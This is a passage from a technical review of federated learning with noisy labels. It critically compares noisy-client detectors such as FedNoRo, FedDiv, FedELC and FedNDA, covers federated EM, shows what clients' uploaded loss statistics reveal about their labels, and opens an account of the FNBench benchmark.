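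| E (noisy) | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

After rescaling, B and E are far from the other three hospitals. E stands out mainly because of its loss on healthy scans, even though that loss is lower than any hospital's loss on malignant scans. But the rescaling is sensitive to extreme values. If a sixth hospital had a loss of 11.5 on malignant scans, B's rescaled value would drop from 1.0 to 0.1.

Wu and colleagues consider the procedure private because clients upload only average losses. However, the server can see from gaps in the vector which classes a client lacks, and if a client has only one image of a class, the average is that image's loss.

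### Errors that depend on the client's data

Xu and colleagues' procedure can give a noisy client labels from classes it doesn't have, which may make the client easier to find. Wu and colleagues instead define heterogeneous instance-dependent noise, in which the probability of each wrong label depends on the image and on the client's own data distribution. They simulate it on each noisy client as follows.

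1. They train a separate network on the client's correctly labelled data.
2. For each image, they compute the misclassification probability, which is 1 minus the probability the network gives to the true class.
3. They draw the client's noise rate from a range such as 30% to 50%.
4. They select that share of the images at random, favouring those with a high misclassification probability.
5. They give each selected image a wrong label, drawn in proportion to the network's probabilities for the other classes.

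Suppose the network gives a healthy scan probabilities of 60% healthy, 30% benign and 10% malignant. The scan's misclassification probability is 0.4, so each draw is eight times as likely to select it as a scan that the network classifies correctly with 95% confidence. If the scan is selected, its label has a 75% chance of changing to benign and a 25% chance of changing to malignant. A network trained at a cancer hospital would give different probabilities, so the two hospitals would make different errors.

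This noise is harder to detect from losses because it falls mostly on difficult images, which might have had high losses even with correct labels. The test still favours client-level detection, since clean clients have no wrong labels and at least 30% of each noisy client's labels are wrong.

### Detection on brain scans

Wu and colleagues tested detection on brain CT slices showing five types of bleeding, some much rarer than others. They divided the slices among 20 clients. Six clients were noisy in the $\rho = 0.3$ setting and eight in the $\rho = 0.4$ setting, with noise rates of 30% to 50%. The table gives recall and precision (%) for noisy clients. All versions use a two-component mixture, and the confidence score comes from FedNoiL.

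| Client score | Recall, ρ = 0.3 | Precision, ρ = 0.3 | Recall, ρ = 0.4 | Precision, ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | 100.0 | 54.5 | 87.5 | 63.6 |
| confidence | 16.7 | 8.3 | 37.5 | 25.0 |
| average loss | 94.6 | 57.1 | 78.8 | 60.6 |
| average loss, logit adjustment | 100.0 | 47.1 | 89.4 | 80.5 |
| per-class loss | 97.2 | 90.6 | 65.8 | 100.0 |
| per-class loss, logit adjustment | 99.5 | 97.8 | 81.1 | 100.0 |
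| full FedNoRo detector | 99.7 | 98.8 | 90.2 | 100.0 |

At $\rho = 0.3$, the mixture flagged all six noisy clients and five clean ones when it used the LID scores from FedCorr. With the confidence score, it flagged 12 clients, only one of them noisy, which is worse than the precision of about 30% expected from flagging clients at random.

Separating the classes made the largest difference to precision at both noise levels, but at $\rho = 0.4$ it lowered recall from 78.8% to 65.8%. Logit adjustment and rescaling then raised recall to 90.2%. Logit adjustment was less reliable with a single average, lowering precision at $\rho = 0.3$ and raising it at $\rho = 0.4$.

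Each figure is an average over 10,000 fits of the mixture to the same client scores. The fits differ only in the random seed, which sets where the fitting algorithm starts. A recall of 99.7% therefore means that the result hardly depended on the starting point in this one federation. It doesn't measure how often the detector would succeed with other clients or other errors.

Wu and colleagues also report a "matching ratio", defined as the ratio of successfully identified noisy clients. That would be the same as recall, but their table gives LID a recall of 100% and a matching ratio of 0. The numbers fit better if the ratio is the share of fits that classified all 20 clients correctly. LID never achieved this, because its fits always included false alarms.

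On this reading, the full detector classified every client correctly in 98.3% of fits at $\rho = 0.3$ and in 88.8% at $\rho = 0.4$. The average recall of 90.2% at $\rho = 0.4$ then implies that the detector found only about one of the eight noisy clients in the remaining 11.2% of fits. A server that fitted the mixture only once would therefore miss nearly all the noisy clients about one time in nine.

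### Training after detection

In the second stage of FedNoRo, clean clients continue with ordinary training and logit adjustment. Noisy clients use knowledge distillation, which trains a model to reproduce another model's predictions. Their loss is

$$L = \lambda\, L_{\text{KL}} + (1-\lambda)\, L_{\text{CE}}$$

where $L_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the local predictions are from the global model's, and $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy against the recorded labels. The weight $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 0.8, so noisy clients rely on their labels at first and increasingly on the global model, before they can memorise their errors.

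The server also gives noisy clients less weight in the average, according to how far their models are from the clean clients' models:

$$w_{\text{new}} = \frac{\sum_i n_i\, e^{-D(i)}\, w_i}{\sum_i n_i\, e^{-D(i)}}$$

Here $D(i)$ is the distance from client $i$'s model weights to those of the nearest clean client, divided by the largest such distance. It is 0 for clean clients and at most 1 for noisy ones. Even the most distant client has a factor of $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$, so this distance-aware aggregation never excludes a client.

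The following results show what each part contributes on the brain scans, at $\rho = 0.4$ and noise rates of 30% to 50%. Balanced accuracy averages the recall for each class, so rare types of bleeding count as much as common ones. The figures (%) are the best reached during training.

| Method | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| FedCorr | 53.6 |
| FedAvg | 60.5 |
| FedCorr with logit adjustment | 62.2 |
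| FedAvg with logit adjustment | 66.6 |
| the same, without the flagged clients | 69.7 |
| full FedNoRo | 70.7 |

FedNoRo beats FedAvg by 10 points. Logit adjustment accounts for 6 of those points, and leaving out the flagged clients accounts for 3. Bringing those clients back with distillation and distance-aware aggregation adds only 1 point. Distillation with ordinary averaging reached 64.5%, which is worse than treating all clients alike, probably because the global model had also learned from the wrong labels.

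FedCorr scored 6 to 8 points below FedAvg in all eight noisy settings on these scans. Wu and colleagues blame the uneven class frequencies, but FedCorr with logit adjustment also did worse than logit adjustment alone. False alarms could explain this, since FedCorr replaces labels on the clients it flags.

### Images of one class that differ between clients

FedNoRo assumes that correctly labelled images of the same class have similar losses on every client. Wu and colleagues justify this by pointing to the strict protocols of medical imaging, which make scans of a given disease look much the same at different hospitals. Their simulations also satisfy the assumption, because they divided a single dataset among the clients at random within each class.

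In *FedPCA*, a later paper with the same first author, Wu, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when images differ. They added random pixel noise to the images of a minority of clients, leaving the labels correct, and gave wrong labels to some of the other clients. Both groups had higher losses than the ordinary clients. Which group had the higher loss depended on how rare the altered images were and how many labels were wrong, so loss alone was not a reliable way to tell the groups apart.

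The aim was a model that works well on both ordinary and altered images. FedISM, an existing method with this aim, gives more weight to clients whose data the model handles badly. On brain scans, it also gave more weight to the mislabelled clients. Adding FedNoRo reduced the weight of the mislabelled clients, but also that of the clients with altered images. The table gives the lower of the two accuracies (%) on ordinary and altered test images when all labels on the noisy clients were wrong.

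| Method | CIFAR-10, ρ = 0.2 | Brain scans, ρ = 0.1 | Skin images, ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 64.0 | 74.4 | 37.8 |
| FedISM | 69.1 | 72.9 | 37.4 |
| FedISM with FedNoRo | 76.5 | 68.8 | 29.2 |
| FedPCA | 79.8 | 80.2 | 54.4 |

Adding FedNoRo helped on CIFAR-10 and hurt on both medical datasets. The brain scan result is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 11.7 points over three runs, and at $\rho = 0.4$ with 60% wrong labels the combination beat FedAvg by 4 points. Wu, Yan and colleagues don't report how many of the clients with altered images FedNoRo flagged, so these results only suggest that its detector confused the two groups.

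FedPCA distinguishes them with a second measurement that needs no labels. Each client groups its images into clusters by their features and computes a dispersion score:

$$S = \ln \frac{\sum_j n_j \lVert \bar{\mu} - \mu_j \rVert^2}{C - 1}$$

where $n_j$ and $\mu_j$ are the size and centre of cluster $j$, $\bar{\mu}$ is the average of all the client's features, and $C$ is the number of classes. Images that the model can tell apart form distant clusters and give a high score. A high loss with a low score therefore suggests unfamiliar images, while a high loss despite a high score suggests wrong labels. The server fits a mixture with three components to the pairs of loss and score, for ordinary clients, clients with unusual images and mislabelled clients. It uses each client's overall average loss, however, so it gives up FedNoRo's comparison within classes.

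### Missing classes and small federations

Filling a missing class with the lowest loss treats that class as evidence of clean labels, because the lowest loss becomes 0 after rescaling, which is the best value any client can have. A client with no samples of a class can't have wrong labels in it, but the missing class provides no evidence about the client's labels either way.

Suppose there are ten classes, and that rescaled losses average 0.2 in each class for clean clients and 0.8 for noisy ones. A noisy client with only three classes has three values of 0.8 and seven of 0. Its squared distance is 3 × 0.36 + 7 × 0.04 = 1.36 from the clean average and 7 × 0.64 = 4.48 from the noisy average. If both components have the same size and spread, the mixture will classify this client as clean. A client with losses of 0.8 would need at least seven of the ten classes to be classified as noisy.

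Wu and colleagues' experiments hardly tested this. On the brain scans, each client had a 0.9 probability of having each of the five classes, so only about 10 of the 100 values needed filling. On the skin images, the probability was 0.99.

*FedSIR* (2026) uses only the classes each client has, so it doesn't need to fill in values for missing ones. It measures how similar a client's classes are to one another in the model's features, and summarises all pairs in two numbers. The server fits its mixture model to these numbers. Clients with fewer than two classes have no pairs, so the server has to leave them out of detection.

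Using only two numbers per client also makes the mixture easier to fit. A two-component mixture in five dimensions has 41 parameters if each component has a full covariance matrix, which describes how the losses of different classes vary together. Twenty clients provide only 100 numbers for estimating these parameters. At $\rho = 0.2$, only four of the clients are noisy, too few to determine a five-dimensional covariance matrix. With 100 classes, the mixture has 10,301 parameters, more than the 10,000 numbers that 100 clients provide. Ignoring the correlations between classes reduces the number of parameters to 401.

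The class averages also become unreliable when there are many classes. If 100 clients share CIFAR-100 equally, each has 500 training images, or about five per class, so one difficult image can change a class average considerably.

### FedELC and groups that do not differ in noise

Jiang, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Noisy Clients in Federated Learning with End-to-end Label Correction*, used FedNoRo's detector in a larger federation. Their method, FedELC, runs the detector after 20 rounds, with ten of the 100 clients training in each round. If clients are selected at random, about 12 will not have trained by then, and that alone may make their losses somewhat higher.

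In most of the experiments, the noise rate rises in equal steps from client to client, and the mixture split the clients into two groups, one with a higher average noise rate than the other. With the human labelling errors of CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, the mixture again produced two groups, and the one labelled clean was slightly larger. Both groups had noise rates of about 40%, however, so the split reflected some difference between the clients other than how many of their labels were wrong.

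FedELC nevertheless did well on CIFAR-10N. On a Dirichlet split with a parameter of 0.5, its average recall across classes was 82.3%, compared with 73.4% for FedAvg and 81.7% for FedNoRo. Since the two groups were equally noisy, separating noisy clients from clean ones cannot explain the gain. Logit adjustment is a more likely cause, because FedELC led FedAvg by only 0.2 points on an even split, where there should be little to correct. On CIFAR-100N with uneven classes, FedELC was 1 to 3 points below FedAvg.

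The detector's mistakes matter more in FedELC than in FedNoRo, because flagged clients change their labels. For each sample, the client learns a soft label, a set of class probabilities that starts almost entirely on the recorded class. It updates the soft labels together with the model by minimising

$$L = L_c + \alpha L_{\text{comp}} + \beta L_e$$

The first term, $L_c$, pulls the model's prediction and the soft label towards each other. The second, $L_{\text{comp}}$, penalises the soft label for differing from the recorded label. $L_e$ is the entropy of the prediction, so it penalises uncertain predictions. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are 0.2 and 0.5. After local training, the client averages the soft label with the model's prediction to estimate the true label.

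The correction makes local training take about 30% longer, so only flagged clients apply it. Jiang and colleagues suggest that clients could also review the samples whose estimated and recorded labels disagree. A reviewer could then catch some of the wrong corrections, including those on clients the server flagged by mistake.

### MaskedOptim

In *Robust Federated Learning against Noisy Clients via Masked Optimization*, Jiang, Wen and colleagues (2025) kept the detector, extended the warm-up to 30 rounds and changed the training that follows. FedELC's entropy term rewards confidence even on samples that are probably mislabelled. Their method, MaskedOptim, applies this term only to the 80% of samples in each mini-batch with the lowest losses. Each flagged client also mixes 20% of the global model it received into its own model before returning it, to limit how far the two drift apart.

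The server then combines the models by their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. Distant models pull on it less than on an average, so the server can reduce their influence without knowing which clients the detector flagged. On CIFAR-10 with symmetric noise rates from 0 to 40%, changing one part at a time gave the following test accuracies (%):

| Version | Accuracy |
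|---|---|
| MaskedOptim | 72.4 |
| with ordinary averaging | 71.7 |
| without the loss mask | 70.3 |
| with distance-aware aggregation | 70.1 |

Distance-aware aggregation, the only one of the three aggregation methods that uses the detector's groups, did worse than ordinary averaging. The detector may have put some useful clients in the wrong group, or the distances may have reflected uneven classes more than wrong labels. The results don't show which explanation is right, because Jiang and colleagues report no precision or recall for the detection step.

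They also tested MaskedOptim on news articles, using four patterns of simulated label noise. FedProx, which doesn't try to detect noisy clients, had the highest F-score in three of them, and Co-teaching had the highest in the fourth, pair flips. MaskedOptim beat plain FedAvg in only one of the four. Image experiments may therefore overstate how much these methods help on other kinds of data.

### FedNDA

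Kieu, Fonbonne and colleagues (2025) also fit a two-component mixture to per-class losses in *FedNDA*, but they treat the component with the larger spread as noisy. They reason that clean clients resemble one another, while noisy clients can go wrong in different ways. This rule would fail if several noisy clients shared the same errors, or if clean clients had very different images.

They divided CIFAR-10 among 20 clients. The detector classified every client correctly, whether 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of them were noisy. K-means, a simpler algorithm that groups points around their averages, detected noisy clients about equally well. Clean and noisy clients were evidently far enough apart in this test that using a Gaussian mixture hardly mattered.

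When all clients were noisy, the detector's accuracy fell to 71.4%. Some decline is unavoidable because the mixture model always classifies one group as clean. The exact figure is puzzling, since a single run with 20 clients can give 70% or 75% but nothing in between. Kieu and colleagues consider a federation with only noisy clients unrealistic, but randomly dividing the images in CIFAR-10N or CIFAR-100N among clients produces one.

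They report final accuracies but no detection results for the opposite case, in which every client is clean. On the brain scans without label noise, FedNoRo reached 73.6%, the same as FedAvg with logit adjustment. False alarms evidently did little harm there, since clients that FedNoRo flags still take part in training with their original labels.

FedNDA also estimates how noisy each flagged client is, and gives noisier clients less weight in the average. It scores each flagged client by the earth mover's distance between the client's loss vector and the average vector of the clean clients. This distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, counting how much has to move and how far. The published formula requires both vectors to have the same total, although noisy clients usually have higher losses. Rescaling the vectors would make the totals equal, but a client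 whose losses were twice the clean average in every class would then have a distance of 0.

Kieu and colleagues report that the scores closely matched the clients' true noise rates. But they first rescaled the scores to the range from which they had drawn those rates. In a real federation, nobody would know that range, so the test shows at most that noisier clients tended to have higher scores. Straight-line distance gave only slightly less accurate estimates.

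### When every client has missing labels

In some medical federations, each hospital labels only the diseases it specialises in. *FedMLP* (2024) studied this setting for images that can show several diseases at once. If training treats unlabelled diseases as absent, it counts every pneumonia case as negative at a hospital that doesn't label pneumonia. Every client then has wrong labels, and the affected diseases differ from client to client.

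*One Round Is All You Need* (Mahanipour and Khamfroush, 2026) compared methods for this setting on chest X-rays, with eight clients and eight diseases. Because every client was noisy, it omitted FedNoRo's detection stage and used only the second stage, as *FedMLP* had done. When each client lacked labels for one disease, FedNoRo's balanced accuracy was 51.5%, compared with 64.3% for FedAvg and 50% for guessing.

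FedNoRo still ranked diseased images above healthy ones almost as well as FedAvg did, with an AUC of 69.9% against 70.7%. Its low balanced accuracy despite a similar AUC suggests that the cut-off for calling a disease present was badly placed. FedMLP, which was designed for this setting, showed the same pattern, with a balanced accuracy of 51.8% and an AUC of 71.3%.

Mahanipour and Khamfroush suggest instead that FedNoRo's mixture model classified most clients as noisy and left too little reliable supervision. But by their own account, the detection stage did not run in this experiment. They also describe the mixture as fitted to each client's per-sample losses, whereas FedNoRo fits it across clients, using each client's average loss for each class. Running the detection stage would probably not have helped, because two groups of clients cannot represent eight clients that each lack labels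 for different diseases.

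## Pooling the clients' mixture models into one filter, 2024

After the server finds the noisy clients, each of them still has to find its wrong labels. When a client fits a mixture model only to its own losses, as in FedCorr, it will flag some correct labels even if it has no wrong ones.

*FedDiv* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that, on the clean client where filtering was least accurate, the client's own mixture model classified 45% of its 1,000 correctly labelled CIFAR-100 images as noisy. The FedDiv method, presented at a conference in 2024, averages all clients' mixture models into one global noise filter. Noisy clients have many correct and many wrong labels, so a clean client can use their mixture models to estimate how high the loss of a wrong label usually is.

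### How FedDiv works

After a warm-up with mixup, each round has these steps.

1. The server sends the global model and the global filter to the selected clients. The filter consists of a mean, a variance and a weight for each of its two components.
2. Each client computes the loss of every sample under the global model. The filter converts the losses into clean probabilities, and the client flags samples below 0.5.
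3. A client that has flagged at least 10% of its samples discards their labels. If the global model gives a flagged image's most probable class a probability of at least 0.75, that class becomes the new label. The client leaves out the other flagged images. A client with fewer flags keeps all its labels.
4. The client trains the model.
5. It computes the losses again, now under its own trained model, and fits a two-component Gaussian mixture to them. Expectation-maximisation (EM) starts from the global filter, so that it converges faster.
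6. The client returns its model weights and the parameters of its mixture.
7. The server stores these parameters in place of the client's previous ones. It then averages the stored parameters of all clients, including those that did not take part in the round.

For component $c$, the averages are

$$\mu_c = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, \mu_{k,c} \qquad s_c^2 = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, s_{k,c}^2 \qquad \lambda_c = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, \lambda_{k,c}$$

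where $n_k$ is the size of client $k$'s dataset and $n$ is the total over all clients.

On CIFAR-10, ten of the 100 clients train in each round. Stored parameters let the filter cover all the clients instead of only those ten, but the average client's parameters are about nine rounds old. Each client also fits its mixture to the losses of its own model, while the filter is applied to the losses of the global model. Local training lowers the losses of the samples it uses, so the two sets of losses differ slightly in scale.

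Clients that have flagged at least 10% of their samples also apply a consistency check in step 4. They train only on images for which the global and local models predict the same class, after correcting the local model for its bias toward common classes. The published formula does not use the recorded label, so a wrong label that passes the filter can stay in the training data even if both models predict a different class.

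### A clean client and a noisy client

Suppose two clients of equal size have fitted these mixtures:

| Filter | Low-loss mean | Standard deviation | Weight | High-loss mean | Standard deviation | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean client | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| noisy client | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| average | 0.2 | 0.125 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

All labels on the clean client are correct, and its high-loss component consists of difficult images. A sample with a loss of 0.5 lies at the centre of that component and eight standard deviations above the mean of the low-loss component, so the client's own mixture gives it a clean probability of almost 0. Under the averaged filter, the weighted densities are 0.107 for the clean component and 0.018 for the noisy one, so the clean probability is 0.107 / (0.107 + 0.018), or about 0.86, and the client keeps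 the label.

The table averages standard deviations to keep the arithmetic simple. FedDiv averages variances instead, which gives standard deviations of 0.15 and 0.45 and a 0.87 probability that the sample is clean.

The clean client's own filter flags losses above 0.23, which covers about 28% of its labels. The averaged filter flags losses above 0.57, which covers about 11%, close to the limit at which FedDiv starts to discard labels. On the noisy client, averaging lowers the threshold from 0.91 to 0.57. The averaged filter flags about 9% of the samples in that client's low-loss component, where the client's own filter flagged almost none. Sharing the filter therefore reduces false alarms overall but adds some on the noisy client.

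### Why averaging differs from a pooled fit

The averaged filter is not the mixture that EM would fit to both clients' losses together. To combine the two high-loss components correctly, the server would need to know how many samples each contains and what their losses add up to. With 500 samples per client, the totals are:

| Client | Samples in the high-loss component | Sum of losses | Sum of squared losses |
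|---|---|---|---|
| clean | 150 | 75 | 43.5 |
| noisy | 250 | 625 | 1,652.5 |
| both | 400 | 700 | 1,696 |

The combined mean is 700 / 400 = 1.75, and the variance is 1,696 / 400 − 1.75² = 1.18, so the standard deviation is 1.09. This calculation, called moment matching, gives the actual mean and spread of the 400 losses, whereas averaging the parameters gave 1.5 and 0.4.

The means differ because FedDiv weights each client by its whole dataset, although the clean client has fewer samples in this component. The spreads differ because averaging variances ignores the distance between the two means. The correct variance is

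$$s^2 = \sum_k v_k\, s_k^2 + \sum_k v_k\, (\mu_k - \mu)^2$$

where $v_k$ is client $k$'s share of the samples in the component. In the example, the first sum is 0.24 and the second is 0.94, so FedDiv's formula leaves out most of the variance. With both components combined correctly, the sample with a loss of 0.5 has a clean probability of 0.76.

Moment matching still groups the clean client's difficult images with the noisy client's wrong labels, because each formed the higher component on its own client. EM on the pooled losses could group them differently. The difficult images have a mean loss of 0.5, which is much closer to the noisy client's low-loss mean of 0.3 than to its high-loss mean of 2.5. Combining the three low-loss groups gives a clean component with mean 0.25, standard deviation 0.22 and weight 0.75, and leaves only the noisy client's high losses in the noisy component. This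 mixture fits the pooled losses better than the moment-matched one and gives the sample a clean probability above 0.99.

The server could approximate such a fit from the parameters FedDiv already collects. In *Federated Gaussian Mixture Models*, Pettersson, Liang and Andresen (2025) multiply the weights of each client's components by that client's share of the data and combine all the components into one large mixture. The server then draws artificial data points from this mixture and fits a new one to them. In their tests on detecting unusual data, this did about as well as fitting to the pooled data, even when the clients differed greatly. They did not test it on label errors.

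*A Federated Generalized Expectation-Maximization Algorithm for Mixture Models* (2026) uses a different rule to decide which components belong together. Each client sends a radius with each component, and the server groups two components only if the distance between their estimates is at most the sum of their radii. Under such a rule, the clean client's difficult images would not automatically count as noisy.

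### Federated expectation-maximisation

A server can also obtain the exact pooled fit without seeing any single loss. In federated EM, all clients work on one mixture from the start:

1. The server sends the current parameters of the mixture to the clients.
2. Each client computes the probability $\gamma_{ic}$ that its sample $i$ belongs to component $c$.
3. For each component, it returns three totals, known as sufficient statistics:

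$$A_{k,c} = \sum_i \gamma_{ic} \qquad B_{k,c} = \sum_i \gamma_{ic}\, \ell_i \qquad C_{k,c} = \sum_i \gamma_{ic}\, \ell_i^2$$

4. The server adds up the clients' totals to get $A_c$, $B_c$ and $C_c$, and computes the new parameters:

$$\mu_c = \frac{B_c}{A_c} \qquad s_c^2 = \frac{C_c}{A_c} - \mu_c^2 \qquad \lambda_c = \frac{A_c}{n}$$

Repeating these steps gives the same result as running EM on all the losses in one place, if every client takes part and the losses stay fixed. Li and colleagues describe FedDiv's filter as an application of federated EM, but each of their clients runs the whole EM algorithm separately, and the server then averages the results.

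In *Federated Majorize-Minimization*, Dieuleveut, Fort and colleagues (2025) recommend adding up statistics before computing parameters for a wide class of algorithms, including EM. Their argument also covers rounds in which only some of the data is available. Statistics averaged over a random sample are unbiased estimates of the full averages, but parameters computed from them are generally biased, because computing means and variances involves division and squaring. *Federated Expectation Maximization with heterogeneity mitigation and variance reduction* (2021) also leaves the maximisation step to the server.

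The drawback of federated EM is that it needs one upload from every client for each iteration, whereas FedDiv needs one from each selected client per round. The messages contain only six numbers, but phones that are often offline would delay every step.

### Clients with different classes and noise rates

Averaging parameters does little harm when the components have similar means and weights on every client, because the variance that averaging leaves out is then close to zero. This similarity is most likely when classes are split evenly across clients and noise rates are similar. An uneven split moves the means apart, because rarely seen classes raise some clients' losses.

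An exact pooled fit would not solve this problem. In the previous section's example, correctly labelled malignant scans had a loss of about 1.6. A clinic with only such scans would flag nearly all of them under either the averaged filter (threshold 0.57) or the pooled mixture (threshold about 0.96). It would then replace many labels with the predictions of a model that has rarely seen malignant scans. The clinic's own mixture would at least compare these scans with one another and keep those with lower losses.

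The shared weights cause errors when noise rates differ between clients. In the example, FedDiv's averaged weights imply that 40% of each client's labels are wrong. On a client with 95% wrong labels, the noisy component should have a weight of 0.95, which would lower the clean probability of a sample with a loss of 0.5 from 0.86 to 0.18.

*Federated Multi-Task Learning under a Mixture of Distributions* (2021) shares the mixture components across clients but lets each client estimate its own mixture weights. The method trains prediction models and does not detect wrong labels, but a noise filter could use the same arrangement. The noisy component's weight could then approach zero on a clean client, which averaging the weights over all clients prevents.

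### How much the shared filter helped

Li and colleagues compared three ways of building the filter, using unevenly split data. The CIFAR-10 test used $p = 0.3$ and $\alpha = 10$, with $\rho = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.5$. The CIFAR-100 test used a less uneven split and less noise. The figures are the best test accuracies (%) reached during training, with standard deviations over five trials.

| Source of the filter | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
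|---|---|---|
| each client's own mixture | 81.3 ± 3.7 | 71.4 ± 0.8 |
| clients in the current round | 83.2 ± 2.6 | 73.1 ± 0.9 |
| all clients | 85.3 ± 2.3 | 74.5 ± 0.3 |

On CIFAR-10, sharing the filter raised accuracy by 4 points over local filters, about twice the standard error of the difference if the trials were independent. The 2-point gain from storing older parameters is less certain. The variants ranked in the same order on CIFAR-100, with much less variation between trials. With local filters, FedDiv's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about the same as FedCorr's 81.6%, so its advantage over FedCorr on that dataset depended on sharing the filter.

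The direct evidence on detection comes from CIFAR-100 with an even split. For the clean client with 45% false alarms, a filter built from the current round's clients reduced the rate to 31.2%, and one built from all clients reduced it to 17.8%. Even the lower rate is above the 10% limit, so FedDiv would still treat this client as noisy. The choice of filter made little difference for a client with a noise level of 0.725, where the local filter classified 91.8% of samples correctly and the shared filter classified 93.6% correctly.

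The other parts of FedDiv also contributed. Without relabelling and the consistency check, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 82.2%. But relabelling itself may have helped little in this setting, because accuracy was 86.8% with the usual confidence limit for relabelling of 0.75 and 87.1% with a limit of 1, which allows hardly any new labels.

In *Learning Locally, Revising Globally*, Tian, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested FedDiv on a Dirichlet split with a parameter of 0.3, which they consider harder than the splits Xu and colleagues used. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) when 60% of clients had asymmetric noise at rates of 20% to 40%.

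| Split | FedAvg, last ten rounds | FedDiv, last ten rounds | FedDiv, best round |
|---|---|---|---|
| even | 83.5 | 93.7 | 93.9 |
| Dirichlet, 0.3 | 70.0 | 26.9 | 80.8 |

On the uneven split, FedDiv at first did better than FedAvg, whose best round reached 75.1%, but then collapsed. A filter that flags rare classes could start this decline, because wrong replacement labels worsen the next global model, which then produces the next losses and labels. Tian and colleagues did not measure how well FedDiv's filter worked in these runs, and they trained for ten local epochs instead of five, so the cause is unknown.

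FedGR pools the losses themselves. Each selected client sends the server the loss of every sample, averaged over the rounds the client has taken part in. The server fits one mixture to all the losses it receives and tells the clients which samples to treat as noisy.

Replacing the pooled filter with separate mixtures on the clients lowered accuracy from 83.9% to 54.6% on an even split when every client had symmetric noise between 50% and 100%. On the Dirichlet split with asymmetric noise of 20% to 40% on every client, it made almost no difference (83.7% and 83.5%). The separate mixtures also used losses from the clients' own models, which memorise wrong labels faster than the global model, so pooling may account for only part of the gain.

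### What the uploads reveal about a client

All these methods send the server something in addition to the model weights:

| Method | Extra upload | What the server can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| FedCorr | one LID score | how spread out the client's predictions are, which depends on its errors and its number of classes |
| FedNoRo | one average loss per class | which classes the client lacks, and which recorded classes look suspect |
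| FedDiv | two means, two variances, two weights | the client's average loss and its estimated share of wrong labels |
| FedGR | one loss per sample, with an identifier | the full distribution of losses and how each one changes |

Xu and colleagues argue that FedCorr preserves privacy because the LID score is a single number computed from predictions and reveals nothing about the raw images. That is reasonable as far as the images are concerned, but the score is collected because it indicates the quality of a client's labels, and a hospital may not want others to know how often its diagnoses are wrong.

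Li and colleagues go further and say that FedDiv's parameters avoid any risk of leaking private data, because they reflect only the distribution of label noise. Pettersson and colleagues, whose clients upload the same kind of parameters, acknowledge that they expose statistical information about local data. After a maximisation step, multiplying each mean by its weight and adding the results gives the client's exact average loss. In the example, this is 0.22 for the clean client and 1.40 for the noisy one, so FedDiv's server gets all the information in FedCNL's average loss, and more. The upload can also be misleading, since the clean client appears to have 30% wrong labels. Unlike FedNoRo's vector, it does not show which classes a client has.

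The average losses that Wu and colleagues consider private can in principle reveal more than missing classes. *Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores* (Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2021) shows that an average loss can reveal every label in a dataset if an attacker chooses the predictions. Suppose there are three images and two classes, A and B, and the predictions favour A by odds of $e$, $e^2$ and $e^4$ to 1. Labelling the first, second or third image B instead of A then adds exactly 1, 2 or 4 to the total loss, respectively. If the total is 5 above its minimum, the first and third images must be labelled B, because no other combination adds up to 5.

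A dishonest server could use FedGR to recover the recorded labels without seeing the images. It could send a model that predicts 60% healthy, 30% benign and 10% malignant for every scan. Each loss would then be 0.51, 1.20 or 2.30, depending only on the recorded label. Tian and colleagues argue that the server cannot recover a label from a loss because many combinations of images and labels produce the same value, but this doesn't apply when the model makes the same prediction for every image. Averaging the losses over rounds doesn't prevent this, because the server can calculate the newest loss from two successive averages.

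Clients might notice a model that gives every image the same prediction, but Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2021) found in *Reconstructing Test Labels from Noisy Loss Functions* that an attacker can add hard-to-detect label inference to an ordinary neural network, and that the attack can work even when the reported losses contain random noise. FedDiv is less exposed to such attacks because its clients train the model before they compute the losses for their mixtures.

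*Privacy-Preserving Distributed Expectation Maximization for Gaussian Mixture Model using Subspace Perturbation* (Li, Gundersen and colleagues, 2022) proves that the statistics a client sends in federated EM reveal its data completely if it has only one sample. The client sends $\gamma$ and $\gamma \ell$, and dividing the second by the first gives $\ell$. With hundreds of samples, the server sees only weighted sums, although it receives new ones at each iteration. The server needs only the totals over all clients, so the clients can compute them under a protocol that hides the individual contributions. Li, Gundersen and colleagues do this with random values that do not affect the fitted mixture. FedDiv's server, by contrast, stores each client's parameters separately.

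Tian and colleagues point out that the known attacks that reconstruct images use gradients or changes in model weights, which ordinary federated averaging already exposes. Encryption that reveals only the average model would hide each client's gradients and weight changes, but it would not protect a loss or mixture that the client sends separately.

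## Tests of the methods under common conditions

The papers that introduced these methods used different networks, data splits and training schedules, so their reported accuracies can't be compared directly. A few later studies ran several methods under the same conditions. The largest is FNBench, in which Jiang and colleagues tested eighteen methods on six datasets. No method was best in every test, and some that had beaten plain FedAvg in their original papers scored well below it.

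### The design of FNBench

The eighteen methods fall into four groups:

- **General methods:** FedAvg, FedProx and FedExP, which make no attempt to handle wrong labels.
- **Robust aggregation rules:** four ways for the server to combine models so that a few bad ones do little damage.
- **Single-dataset methods, run on each client:** six methods, including Co-teaching, DivideMix and symmetric cross-entropy, a loss function that reacts less strongly to wrong labels.
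- **Federated methods for noisy labels:** RoFL, FedLSR, FedRN, FedNoRo and FedELC.

The eighteen methods do not include FedCorr or FedDiv. Jiang and colleagues point out that it is hard to divide a fixed number of rounds among FedCorr's stages, and they give only one FedCorr result, on Clothing1M. They did not test FedDiv.

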